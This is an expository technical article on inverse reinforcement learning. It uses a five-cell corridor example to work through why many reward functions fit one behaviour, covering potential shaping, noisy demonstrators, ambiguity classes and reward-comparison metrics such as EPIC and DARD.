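# Testing inferred rewards with a second learner: identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

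## The many-rewards problem and the idea of testing with a second learner

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An IRL method starts with a record of behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes or a mouse's path through a maze, and looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, that gives the recorded behaviour a high total. Many different reward functions usually meet that condition. One proposed way to choose among them is to train a second learner, a fresh agent that never sees the original behaviour, on a candidate reward. If the second learner quickly comes to behave like the first agent, that counts in the candidate's favour.

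### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

In ordinary reinforcement learning somebody writes down the reward, and an agent finds out by trial and error how to collect as much of it as it can. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next) and a discount factor. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on, and the best attainable values satisfy the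 Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best available step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal policy takes such a step in every state.

An agent moves left or right in a corridor of five cells. Moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is, and the run ends when it reaches the exit in cell 5. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to move right in every cell, so cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.729.

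An agent that starts without knowing the layout has to discover this. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, which estimates what the action is worth in that state. After each step, the agent moves the entry part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the largest entry for the state it has reached. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent moves each entry half the way. The first time it moves from cell 4 into the exit, the entry for "right in cell 4" rises to 0.5, and everything else stays at zero. On the next pass, the entry for "right in cell 3" rises to 0.225. Positive values spread backwards from the exit in this way, about one cell per run. The agent also has to try moves that look worse now and then, because it cannot learn about moves it never tries. The amount of experience a learner needs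 is the number of steps all of this takes.

IRL is the reverse problem, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They meant it for teaching machines skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The observed agent is called the demonstrator. In the corridor, the demonstrator always goes right, and the task is to infer what reward it is optimising.

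### Why anyone wants the reward and not just a copy

Copying the demonstrator is simpler. Behaviour cloning treats the record as a list of states, each labelled with the correct action, and trains a model to predict those actions without inferring what the demonstrator wants. This works perfectly in the corridor, where "always go right" is a very short description of the behaviour.

The case for learning a reward comes from larger problems. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. A clone learns which way the expert turned at the junctions on those routes. A reward that weighs distance against traffic also determines which way to turn at junctions the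 expert never visited, and it still does so after a road closes. Engineers can't always write such a reward by hand. Rawat and Rust note that reinforcement learning theory offers no guidance on the right reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

An inferred reward can be useful without being succinct. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning known to Rawat and Rust inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. An argument that relies on the true reward being simple should therefore not assume that the inferred one will be simple too.

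### Many rewards, one behaviour

If the demonstrator's reward is zero for every step, all policies are equally good, so going right is consistent with that reward. If the reward for reaching the exit is 100 instead of 1, the demonstrator still goes right. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) treat both cases as defects of representation. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states express the same incentives as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in different units, and no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward. They distinguish these cases from a more serious one, in which two rewards express different incentives but the observed behaviour is optimal under both.

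Adding a constant to every state's reward can change which behaviour is best if the agent can end the episode. Amin and Singh prove that such a shift changes nothing, but their proof assumes an agent that collects rewards forever. In the corridor, the episode ends at the exit. With 1 added to the reward for every step, an agent that walks straight out from cell 1 collects a discounted total of about 4.17, while one that paces without ever leaving collects 10. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, therefore accepts constant shifts only where the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

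Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the problem persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not solve it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain informally that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing.

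Three candidates for the corridor show how different the explanations can look.

- Reward A pays 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise.
- Reward B is reward A plus potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, so the optimal policies stay as they were. Reward B uses the optimal values under A as Φ, with 0 at the exit.
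- Reward C pays 0 for pressing right and −1 for pressing left, wherever the agent is.

Working out the payments step by step gives the following.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 4, into the exit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left in cell 1 (stays put) | 0 | −0.0729 | −1 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −0.1539 | −1 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | −0.171 | −1 |
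| Left from cell 4 | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |

Going right everywhere is optimal under all three reward functions. Someone who read them as descriptions of motive would say that A's agent wants to get out and C's agent dislikes the left button. B is harder to interpret because it came from A but no longer has the bonus at the exit, and its individual rewards look more like C's.

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, IRL algorithms use a built-in preference to return just one. Rawat and Rust describe the different algorithms as different principles for choosing a reward from the set that fits. Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Later maximum-entropy methods choose the model of behaviour that assumes as little as possible beyond the data. These tie-breaking conventions are reasonable, but they add no evidence about the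 demonstrator, which is why a test with a separate source of evidence is attractive.

### The proposal

The test holds each candidate reward fixed and trains a new learner in the corridor on that reward alone, starting from an empty table. It counts the steps until the learner's policy agrees with the demonstrator's in every cell. Because exploration is partly random, the count is averaged over many runs. The preferred candidate is the one from which the learner reproduces the behaviour in the fewest steps on average.

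The procedure has two separable parts. The retraining test checks only whether the second learner ends up behaving like the demonstrator. The speed test ranks the candidate rewards that pass by how little experience the second learner needed with each. Researchers use several names for parts of the procedure, including relearning, retraining, transfer and policy-level validation.

There are good reasons for the retraining half of the test. If a reward states a goal, another agent should be able to learn that goal from it and pursue it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes a robotics engineer who wants IRL to produce a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour when a downstream learning algorithm trains on it. Retraining checks that property directly. It also rules out the zero reward, which no quantity of demonstrations can exclude. A Q-learner that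 receives only zeros keeps a table of zeros, so it wanders unless its tie-breaking rule happens to favour going right.

The speed half rests on an intuition about explanation. *Focus* (adamShimi, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system is goal-directed if modelling it as having a goal gives accurate and efficient predictions of what it does. On this view, a good goal attribution compresses behaviour, as when "it wants the exit" replaces a list of moves. One might then infer that a compact explanation should be easy to learn from, and that the candidate which teaches the behaviour fastest explains the most behaviour with the least description.

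That last step has a gap, because efficiency means different things for an observer and a learner. An observer predicts efficiently if he has little to write down and compute, while a learner is efficient if it needs few steps before its table favors the right actions. That number of steps depends heavily on where along the route the rewards are given, which a designer can change without changing the goal. Reward A is very short to state, but a learner gets no information from it until it first reaches the exit by chance.

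### Imitation, prediction and knowing what the agent wants

Whether this is a good test depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences need to match the demonstrator's true intentions when someone uses IRL to understand the demonstrator, but not necessarily when they use it to imitate the demonstrator.

For imitation, the natural check is to put the second learner in the demonstrator's environment and compare the two. The learner can pass this check even if the demonstrator's goal remains unknown. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, and noted that it may never recover that reward. In the corridor, A, B and C all pass. A user who only wants a machine that walks to the exit can use whichever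 trains fastest, so the speed test is useful to that user.

Predicting behaviour in new situations requires more than matching the behaviour already observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has hardly varied the tax. A model that only summarises what Danes do under the high tax is little help in predicting what they would do under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences behind the purchases and computed what people would do under other rates. The rewards in the corridor example can be tested similarly by changing the corridor. If the exit moves to cell 1, an agent with reward A turns round, while an agent with reward C keeps pressing right until it stands against the far wall, even though the two behaved the same way in the original corridor. Prediction does not always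 require the exact reward, though. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward that fits the data.

A further aim is to know what the agent wants. This is needed to judge whether the Danish reform would leave people better off, and not just to predict what they would buy. It requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward and behaviour are linked, such as optimal or noisily optimal choice. If that assumption is wrong, a reward can fit the behaviour and still misstate the motive. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb the agent's beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out relevant states. For example, a person who goes right because she believes the left-hand door is locked may appear to dislike going left.

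The demonstrator's competence also complicates the test. *Focus* gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, playing against its stronger successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo loses every time, but it would be odd to conclude that it has stopped playing to win. A second learner would have to lose too in order to reproduce AlphaGo's results, and a reward for winning might train it to stop losing. Learning speed doesn't settle the question either. Inferring that the reward that teaches the behaviour fastest is the demonstrator's own requires a reason to think that demonstrators tend to have rewards from which other agents learn quickly, and neither the behaviour nor the training runs provide one.

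## Finding which rewards the behaviour cannot tell apart

The ambiguity class of a kind of data is the set of all reward functions that cannot be distinguished using data of that kind, even in unlimited quantity. Working out this set before training a second learner is useful because learners trained on different members of it may behave just like each other. The extent of the set depends on the behavioural model. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, its behaviour shows which action is best in each state but not how much worse the others would have been. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake gives some indication of how much worse that action is.

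### A demonstrator that always acts optimally

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities with which the demonstrator's policy π leads from each state to each other state in one step. Let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The values of the states under π then satisfy

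V = R + γ P_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)^{-1} R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and it equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … Its entry for s and s′ is the discounted number of visits to s′ that an agent starting in s can expect to make. The formula thus adds up the rewards of the states the agent will visit, weighted by how often and how soon it gets there.

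The policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on it. Taking action a in state s is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from this comparison: R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out, and π only has to lead to next states worth at least as much as those that a leads to. That is P_π V ≥ P_a V, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality, which must hold for every other action a:

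(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^{-1} R ≥ 0

There is one such condition for each state and alternative action. Setting R = 0 makes the left-hand side zero whatever the policy and dynamics are, so the zero reward always satisfies the inequality. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) accordingly describe the problem as under-constrained. Because the conditions are linear in R, doubling a solution or adding two solutions gives another solution, so any mixture of two rewards that each explain the behaviour also explains it.

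The corridor shows how much the rewards can vary while still satisfying the inequality. Suppose the agent receives each cell's reward when it is in that cell, and the run ends after it receives the reward in cell 5. For an agent that always goes right, the condition in cell 4 is that the value of cell 5 is at least the value of cell 3, which simplifies to 0.19 R(5) ≥ R(3) + 0.9 R(4). If R(5) is 1 and the rewards in cells 1 to 3 are zero, R(4) can be anything from −0.9 to about 0.21 without changing the best policy. If R(4) is 0.3, the agent does better to pace between cells 3 and 4 forever, which has a value of about 1.58 from cell 4, compared with 1.2 for leaving.

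Rewards that also depend on the action and the next state leave more room. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that such a reward R has a given set of optimal actions exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality for the optimal actions and only for them.

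They call a change from one such reward to another an optimality-preserving transformation. We can also use the condition to construct these rewards. We choose any Ψ as the value of each state, give the demonstrator's action the reward that balances the equation, and give every other action less than would balance it. Setting Ψ to 1000 in cells 1 to 4 and 0 at the exit gives a reward of 100 for each step right in cells 1 to 3 and 1000 for the last step. Every step left can then have a reward of 99, and the agent still always goes right. The corridor has eight rewards to set, two for each of the four cells. We can freely choose four values of Ψ and four penalties for stepping left, so optimal behaviour does not determine any of the eight rewards.

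Ng and Russell's inequality requires only that the demonstrator's action be at least as good as the others, so the zero reward, which makes all actions equally good, satisfies it. Skalse and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under the zero reward, such a demonstrator would sometimes go left, so if it never does, that reward is ruled out. The claim that no quantity of demonstrations can exclude the zero reward therefore depends on letting the demonstrator break ties arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator may leave out some of its optimal actions, its behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal under its reward.

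### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which produced reward B from reward A, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The potential function Φ has to be 0 at any state that ends the run. To see that shaping keeps the optimal policies, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards over the first n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

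The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ). The second of these shrinks towards zero as n grows, and it is exactly zero if the run ends, because Φ is 0 at the terminal state. Shaping therefore lowers the total for every route from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). Since the agent does not choose where it starts, shaping gives no policy an advantage over another.

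Without the condition on the final state, the optimal behaviour could change. If Φ were −2 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, the reward for the last step would be 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. No later reward would offset this, so the agent would do best never to leave.

Reward B uses the optimal values under A as its potential: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for the exit. The step into the exit pays 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The step right from cell 3 pays 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the steps right from cells 1 and 2 also come to 0. For the steps left, the payments are:

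- from cell 4, 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19
- from cell 3, 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171
- from cell 2, 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.1539
- in cell 1, 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.0729

These values match B's rewards in the earlier table, so B is A with shaping added. Two routes from cell 3 confirm this. An agent that steps left once and then walks out collects 0.729 under A and −0.171 under B. An agent that walks straight out collects 0.9 under A and 0 under B. A and B differ by 0.9 on both routes, which is Φ(3). Each reward in B also equals the change in return under A when an agent takes that step and then acts optimally, compared with acting optimally throughout. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of the action, and shaping does not change it.

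Reward C is not a shaped version of A. Matching C's rewards for steps right forces Φ to take the values it has in B, but the reward for a step left from cell 4 would then be −0.19, whereas in C it is −1. Rescaling A does not help, because the penalties vary from cell to cell in B but not in C. A and C have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. For example, suppose two agents start in cell 1, and one presses left forever while the other walks to cell 3 and then paces between cells 3 and 2. Under A both score 0, since neither gets out. Under C the first scores −10 and the second about −4.26.

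This difference can matter for a second learner. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms do not always find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are optimal. A learner that stops short of the optimum on reward A may behave differently from one that stops short on reward C.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a single known environment, more rewards fit the behaviour, as C shows. The paper also reports that a good shaping potential can substantially shorten learning, so A and B may perform differently in a test of learning speed.

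### A demonstrator that makes mistakes

Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator whose choices are partly random. It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) − λ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for randomness, and its average is λ times the entropy of the policy. The demonstrator therefore takes every action sometimes, and a larger λ makes its choices more even. As λ approaches zero, the demonstrator becomes an ordinary optimal agent.

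For this demonstrator a smoothed maximum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation:

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Taking logarithms in the second line and solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. An observer can estimate the policy and the dynamics by counting, but has no access to V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be anything. For any function v from states to numbers, the reward

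r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

explains the policy π, and the value function that goes with it is v.

To check this, we use v as the value of the next state. The γE[v(s′)] terms cancel, which leaves Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of these numbers is v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the Bellman equation, and the formula for the policy gives back π. To show that no other function satisfies the equation, Cao and colleagues consider the gap between any solution and v. The smallest gap must be at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, and the largest must be at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The gap is therefore zero everywhere.

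Setting v = 0 gives the log-policy reward, r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s). This reward is a candidate for every policy that gives all actions positive probability, but it contains no information beyond the policy itself. Every state has value zero under it, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods effectively assume a constant value function, and so implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

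In the corridor, suppose a demonstrator goes right nine times out of ten in every cell, and λ is 1. Two of the rewards that explain this policy are:

| Step | v = 0 | v = 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Right from cell 4, into the exit | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| Left in cell 1 (stays put) | −2.303 | −2.230 |
| Left from cell 2 | −2.303 | −2.149 |
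| Left from cell 3 | −2.303 | −2.132 |
| Left from cell 4 | −2.303 | −2.113 |

The reward on the right gives a bonus of 1 for getting out, and the one on the left gives no bonus. Both lead to the same policy, so watching this demonstrator in this corridor for longer would never reveal whether it values the exit.

The class is still smaller than for an optimal demonstrator. Cao and colleagues count the remaining degrees of freedom. With n states and k actions, there are nk reward values to find, and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n. In the corridor, four of the eight degrees of freedom remain, one for each value of v. The count assumes that the observer knows λ. Doubling both λ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so if λ is unknown, the reward's scale is unknown too. Observing behaviour under the same reward but with sufficiently different dynamics or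 another discount factor can determine v up to a constant.

The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next states, so all the rewards that explain a noisy policy are shaped versions of one another. In particular, shaping the demonstrator's true reward with its own value function gives the log-policy reward. This is the same operation that turned A into B.

In Boltzmann rationality, another common model of mistakes, the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking that action and acting optimally from then on, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. This demonstrator evaluates each action as if it would make no mistakes later, whereas the entropy-regularised demonstrator takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train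 and a slightly faster route with several changes. The faster route is best for someone who never misses a connection, but a traveller who sometimes does may prefer the direct train.

Both models leave the same ambiguity. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the log-policy reward must be shifted in each state so that the most likely action has reward 0. For a demonstrator with β = 1 that goes right 73 per cent of the time in every cell, the shifted reward is 0 for going right and −1 for going left. This is reward C, which therefore restates a policy.

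We can tell A from C by the demonstrator's mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reward A and β = 10 goes right 67 per cent of the time in cell 1 and 87 per cent of the time in cell 4, because turning back reduces the return more near the exit. With reward C, it makes mistakes equally often in every cell. Rewards A and B produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart in this corridor even when the demonstrator is noisy.

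### Moving reward between next states

Rewards can also be ambiguous when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose that pressing right in cell 4 takes the agent to the exit four times out of five, and otherwise the agent slips and stays where it is. A reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for slipping gives the action an expected reward of 0.8. So does a reward of 0 for reaching the exit and 4 for slipping. An agent that plans by expected reward behaves identically in both cases, so its behaviour can't show which outcome it is rewarded for.

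Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that leaves its expected value the same for every state and action. The reward for a transition that cannot happen, such as a jump from cell 1 straight to the exit, can therefore take any value. They show that rewards that differ only by redistribution have the same complete table of Q-values. Anything computed from the Q-values is then also the same, including all three kinds of policy discussed so far. Cao and colleagues do not encounter redistribution because their rewards depend only on the state and the action. This restriction removes the ambiguity only by assuming that the agent has no motives that concern outcomes.

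### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

A large ambiguity class is harmless if all its members give the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating both the data and the use as functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. Two rewards are in the same ambiguity class when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

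f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The condition does not depend on the algorithm. If the condition fails, a better IRL method cannot guarantee the right answer from the same data without adding assumptions.

If the data show all the optimal actions in every state, the inferred reward can safely be used to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, but not to rank all the policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the dynamics and discount factor, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently, except where there is only one state and two actions. Noisy demonstrators reveal more, because a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling, so an observer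 of such a demonstrator can recover the full ranking, provided the assumed model of its mistakes is correct.

The retraining test is also a use of the reward in this sense. When the second learner trains in the demonstrator's environment and learning runs to completion, the test computes an optimal policy for each candidate reward. Every member of the ambiguity class gives the same set of optimal policies, so they all pass. The test can detect a reward that an IRL algorithm inferred incorrectly, but it cannot distinguish between candidates that fit the behaviour equally well.

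In practice observers see routes, not policies, and a route gives no information about places the agent did not go. A noisy demonstrator eventually visits every state it can reach, so only the rewards for unreachable transitions become arbitrary. An optimal demonstrator that always starts in cell 3 never enters cells 1 and 2, so the only constraint on the rewards there is that they must not make it worthwhile to turn back.

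Comparisons between routes, in which a person says which of two is better, leave a different set of rewards indistinguishable. If the person's errors follow a Boltzmann pattern and the comparisons include fragments of routes as well as whole ones, Skalse and colleagues find that unlimited data determine the reward for every possible transition. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they show the order of the total rewards but not the sizes of the differences between them. A person who values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 3 ranks them in the same order as one who values them at 0, 1 and 1.5. But only the first would give up the middle outcome for an even chance of the best or the worst, because that gamble is worth 1.5 to the first person and 0.75 to the second.

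Combining different kinds of data can rule out more rewards than one kind alone. Q-values rule out rewards that differ by shaping but not those that differ by redistribution, while the exact totals of complete routes rule out those that differ by redistribution but not all those that differ by shaping. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources of data within one environment have similar ambiguities, which limits what an observer can gain by combining them.

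The table below applies when data are unlimited, the behavioural model is correct and its noise level is known, and the inferred reward is used under the same dynamics and discount factor as the observed behaviour.

| Kind of data | Rewards left indistinguishable | Uses that are safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that may leave out some optimal actions | With state rewards, every solution of Ng and Russell's inequality, including R = 0 | Copying the policy directly; retraining on a reward from this set may not reproduce it |
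| Optimal policy that takes all optimal actions | All rewards with the same optimal actions (A, B and C) | Computing an optimal policy, but not ranking the others |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | Rewards that differ by potential shaping and redistribution (A and B) | Computing an optimal policy; ranking all policies |
| Routes of an optimal demonstrator that takes all optimal actions | As for its policy, with rewards almost free in states it never visits | Acting optimally from the same starting states |
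| Routes of a noisy demonstrator | As for its policy, with any reward for unreachable transitions | Ranking policies from the same starting states |
| Comparisons of route fragments with Boltzmann errors | Rewards that differ only on impossible transitions | Computing an optimal policy; ranking all policies |
| Error-free comparisons of route fragments | At least positive rescaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the payments and keeps 0 at 0 | Ranking the fragments, but not choosing between gambles |

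## Removing candidates that differ only in form

Training a second learner on two shaped copies of the same reward repeats one experiment, so finding the copies first saves work. Comparing the raw numbers does not find them. Over the eight possible steps in the corridor, B's rewards have a correlation of 0.92 with C's and only 0.35 with A's. Sorting the candidates by correlation would therefore pair B with C, although A and B are the two that rank all policies alike.

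### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance between rewards that requires no training, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaped copies:

canon(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, Y)] − E[R(s, U, Y)] − γE[R(X, U, Y)]

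Here X and Y are independent random states, and U is a random action. The function m(s) = E[R(s, U, Y)] is the average reward for taking a random action in s and moving to a random state, and M is the average of m over all states. The formula then becomes R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average is Φ̄ adds γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s) and (γ − 1)Φ̄ to M. Substituting these into the formula cancels the Φ̄ terms and leaves Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which exactly removes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

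In the corridor, let X and Y be uniform over the five cells and U uniform over the two buttons. Reward A gives 1 for arriving at the exit from any other cell, so m is 0.2 in cells 1 to 4 and 0 at the exit, and M is 0.16. The canonical reward for the step into the exit is 1 + 0 − 0.2 − 0.144 = 0.656. For every other step it is 0 + 0.18 − 0.2 − 0.144 = −0.164. For reward B, with the shaping formula applied to every pair of cells, m is −0.181 in cell 4 and 0.619 at the exit, and M is 0.091. The canonical reward for the step into the exit is again 0 + 0.557 + 0.181 − 0.082 = 0.656. For reward C, m is −0.5 in cells 1 to 4 and M is −0.4.

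| Step | Canonical A | Canonical B | Canonical C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | −0.164 | −0.164 | 0.41 |
| Right from cell 4, into the exit | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.86 |
| Left from any cell | −0.164 | −0.164 | −0.59 |

The second stage removes differences of scale by computing the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps called the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together in proportion and 1 for exact opposites. If the sample contains each of the eight possible steps once, A and B have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, while A and C have a correlation of 0.59 and a distance of 0.45.

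Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid. Two of their rewards have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves where it intends, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the two rewards makes a detour to avoid a cliff worthwhile.

To check the distance against trained policies, they used a simulated maze in which a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, trained policies on each, and scored the policies by the true reward, averaging over nine training runs. Two of the rewards came from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. They also hand-built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except for a higher value at a false goal. The distances below come from a sample that mixes random and expert movement.

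| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return in the original maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
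| Mirage | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates the good rewards from the bad ones but does not rank them finely. Mirage has about the same distance as the first adversarial reward but a somewhat worse return. The distance also depends on which steps are sampled. When Gleave and colleagues sampled only random movement, which rarely reaches the false goal, Mirage had a distance of 0.017 and looked better than every learned reward.

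### Steps that cannot happen

The average m(s) includes jumps between any two cells, such as from cell 1 straight to the exit, because a jump that is impossible now may be possible under other dynamics. But behaviour in one environment provides no data on jumps that are impossible there, so a reward learned from that behaviour gives them arbitrary values.

This problem arises even in the corridor. An IRL method might return B as a table with one number for each cell and button, without the shaping formula that extends it to impossible jumps. B would still give the same reward as before for every step an agent can take, but its EPIC distance from A would be 0.40, almost as large as C's, so a search for duplicates would miss it.

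Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a variant, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), that draws next states from a model of the environment:

canon(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S″) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S′, U, S″)]

Here S′ is a state reached by taking a random action from s, and S″ is one reached by taking a random action from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the first two averages now contain only possible steps. The last average can still include impossible steps, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. For the step right from cell 3, it includes the reward for pressing left in cell 2 and landing in cell 3.

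Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD distances with the returns of trained policies in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They took a shaped copy of the true reward and replaced its values on impossible transitions with random noise. Policies trained on this copy did as well as those trained on the true reward (83.4 against 82.4). Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.529 under EPIC. EPIC also ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. A reward learned by regression led to a return of 82.3 and had an EPIC distance of 0.182, while one learned from preferences led to a return of only 32.8 but had a smaller distance of 0.165. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, but that gap is small given how much the returns differed.

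DARD needs a good model of the dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

### STARC and regret

A distance between rewards is more useful if it limits regret, which is the loss, measured by the reward that matters, when someone optimises another reward in its place. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policies of two rewards, regret is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance between the rewards. ‖R‖ is the size of the reward, and K reflects how well the sample covers the steps those policies take. For reward A in the corridor, with the two buttons at the exit included in the sample, the multiplier is about 500. No policy collects more than 1 under A, so the bound is informative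 only if the distance is below about 0.002.

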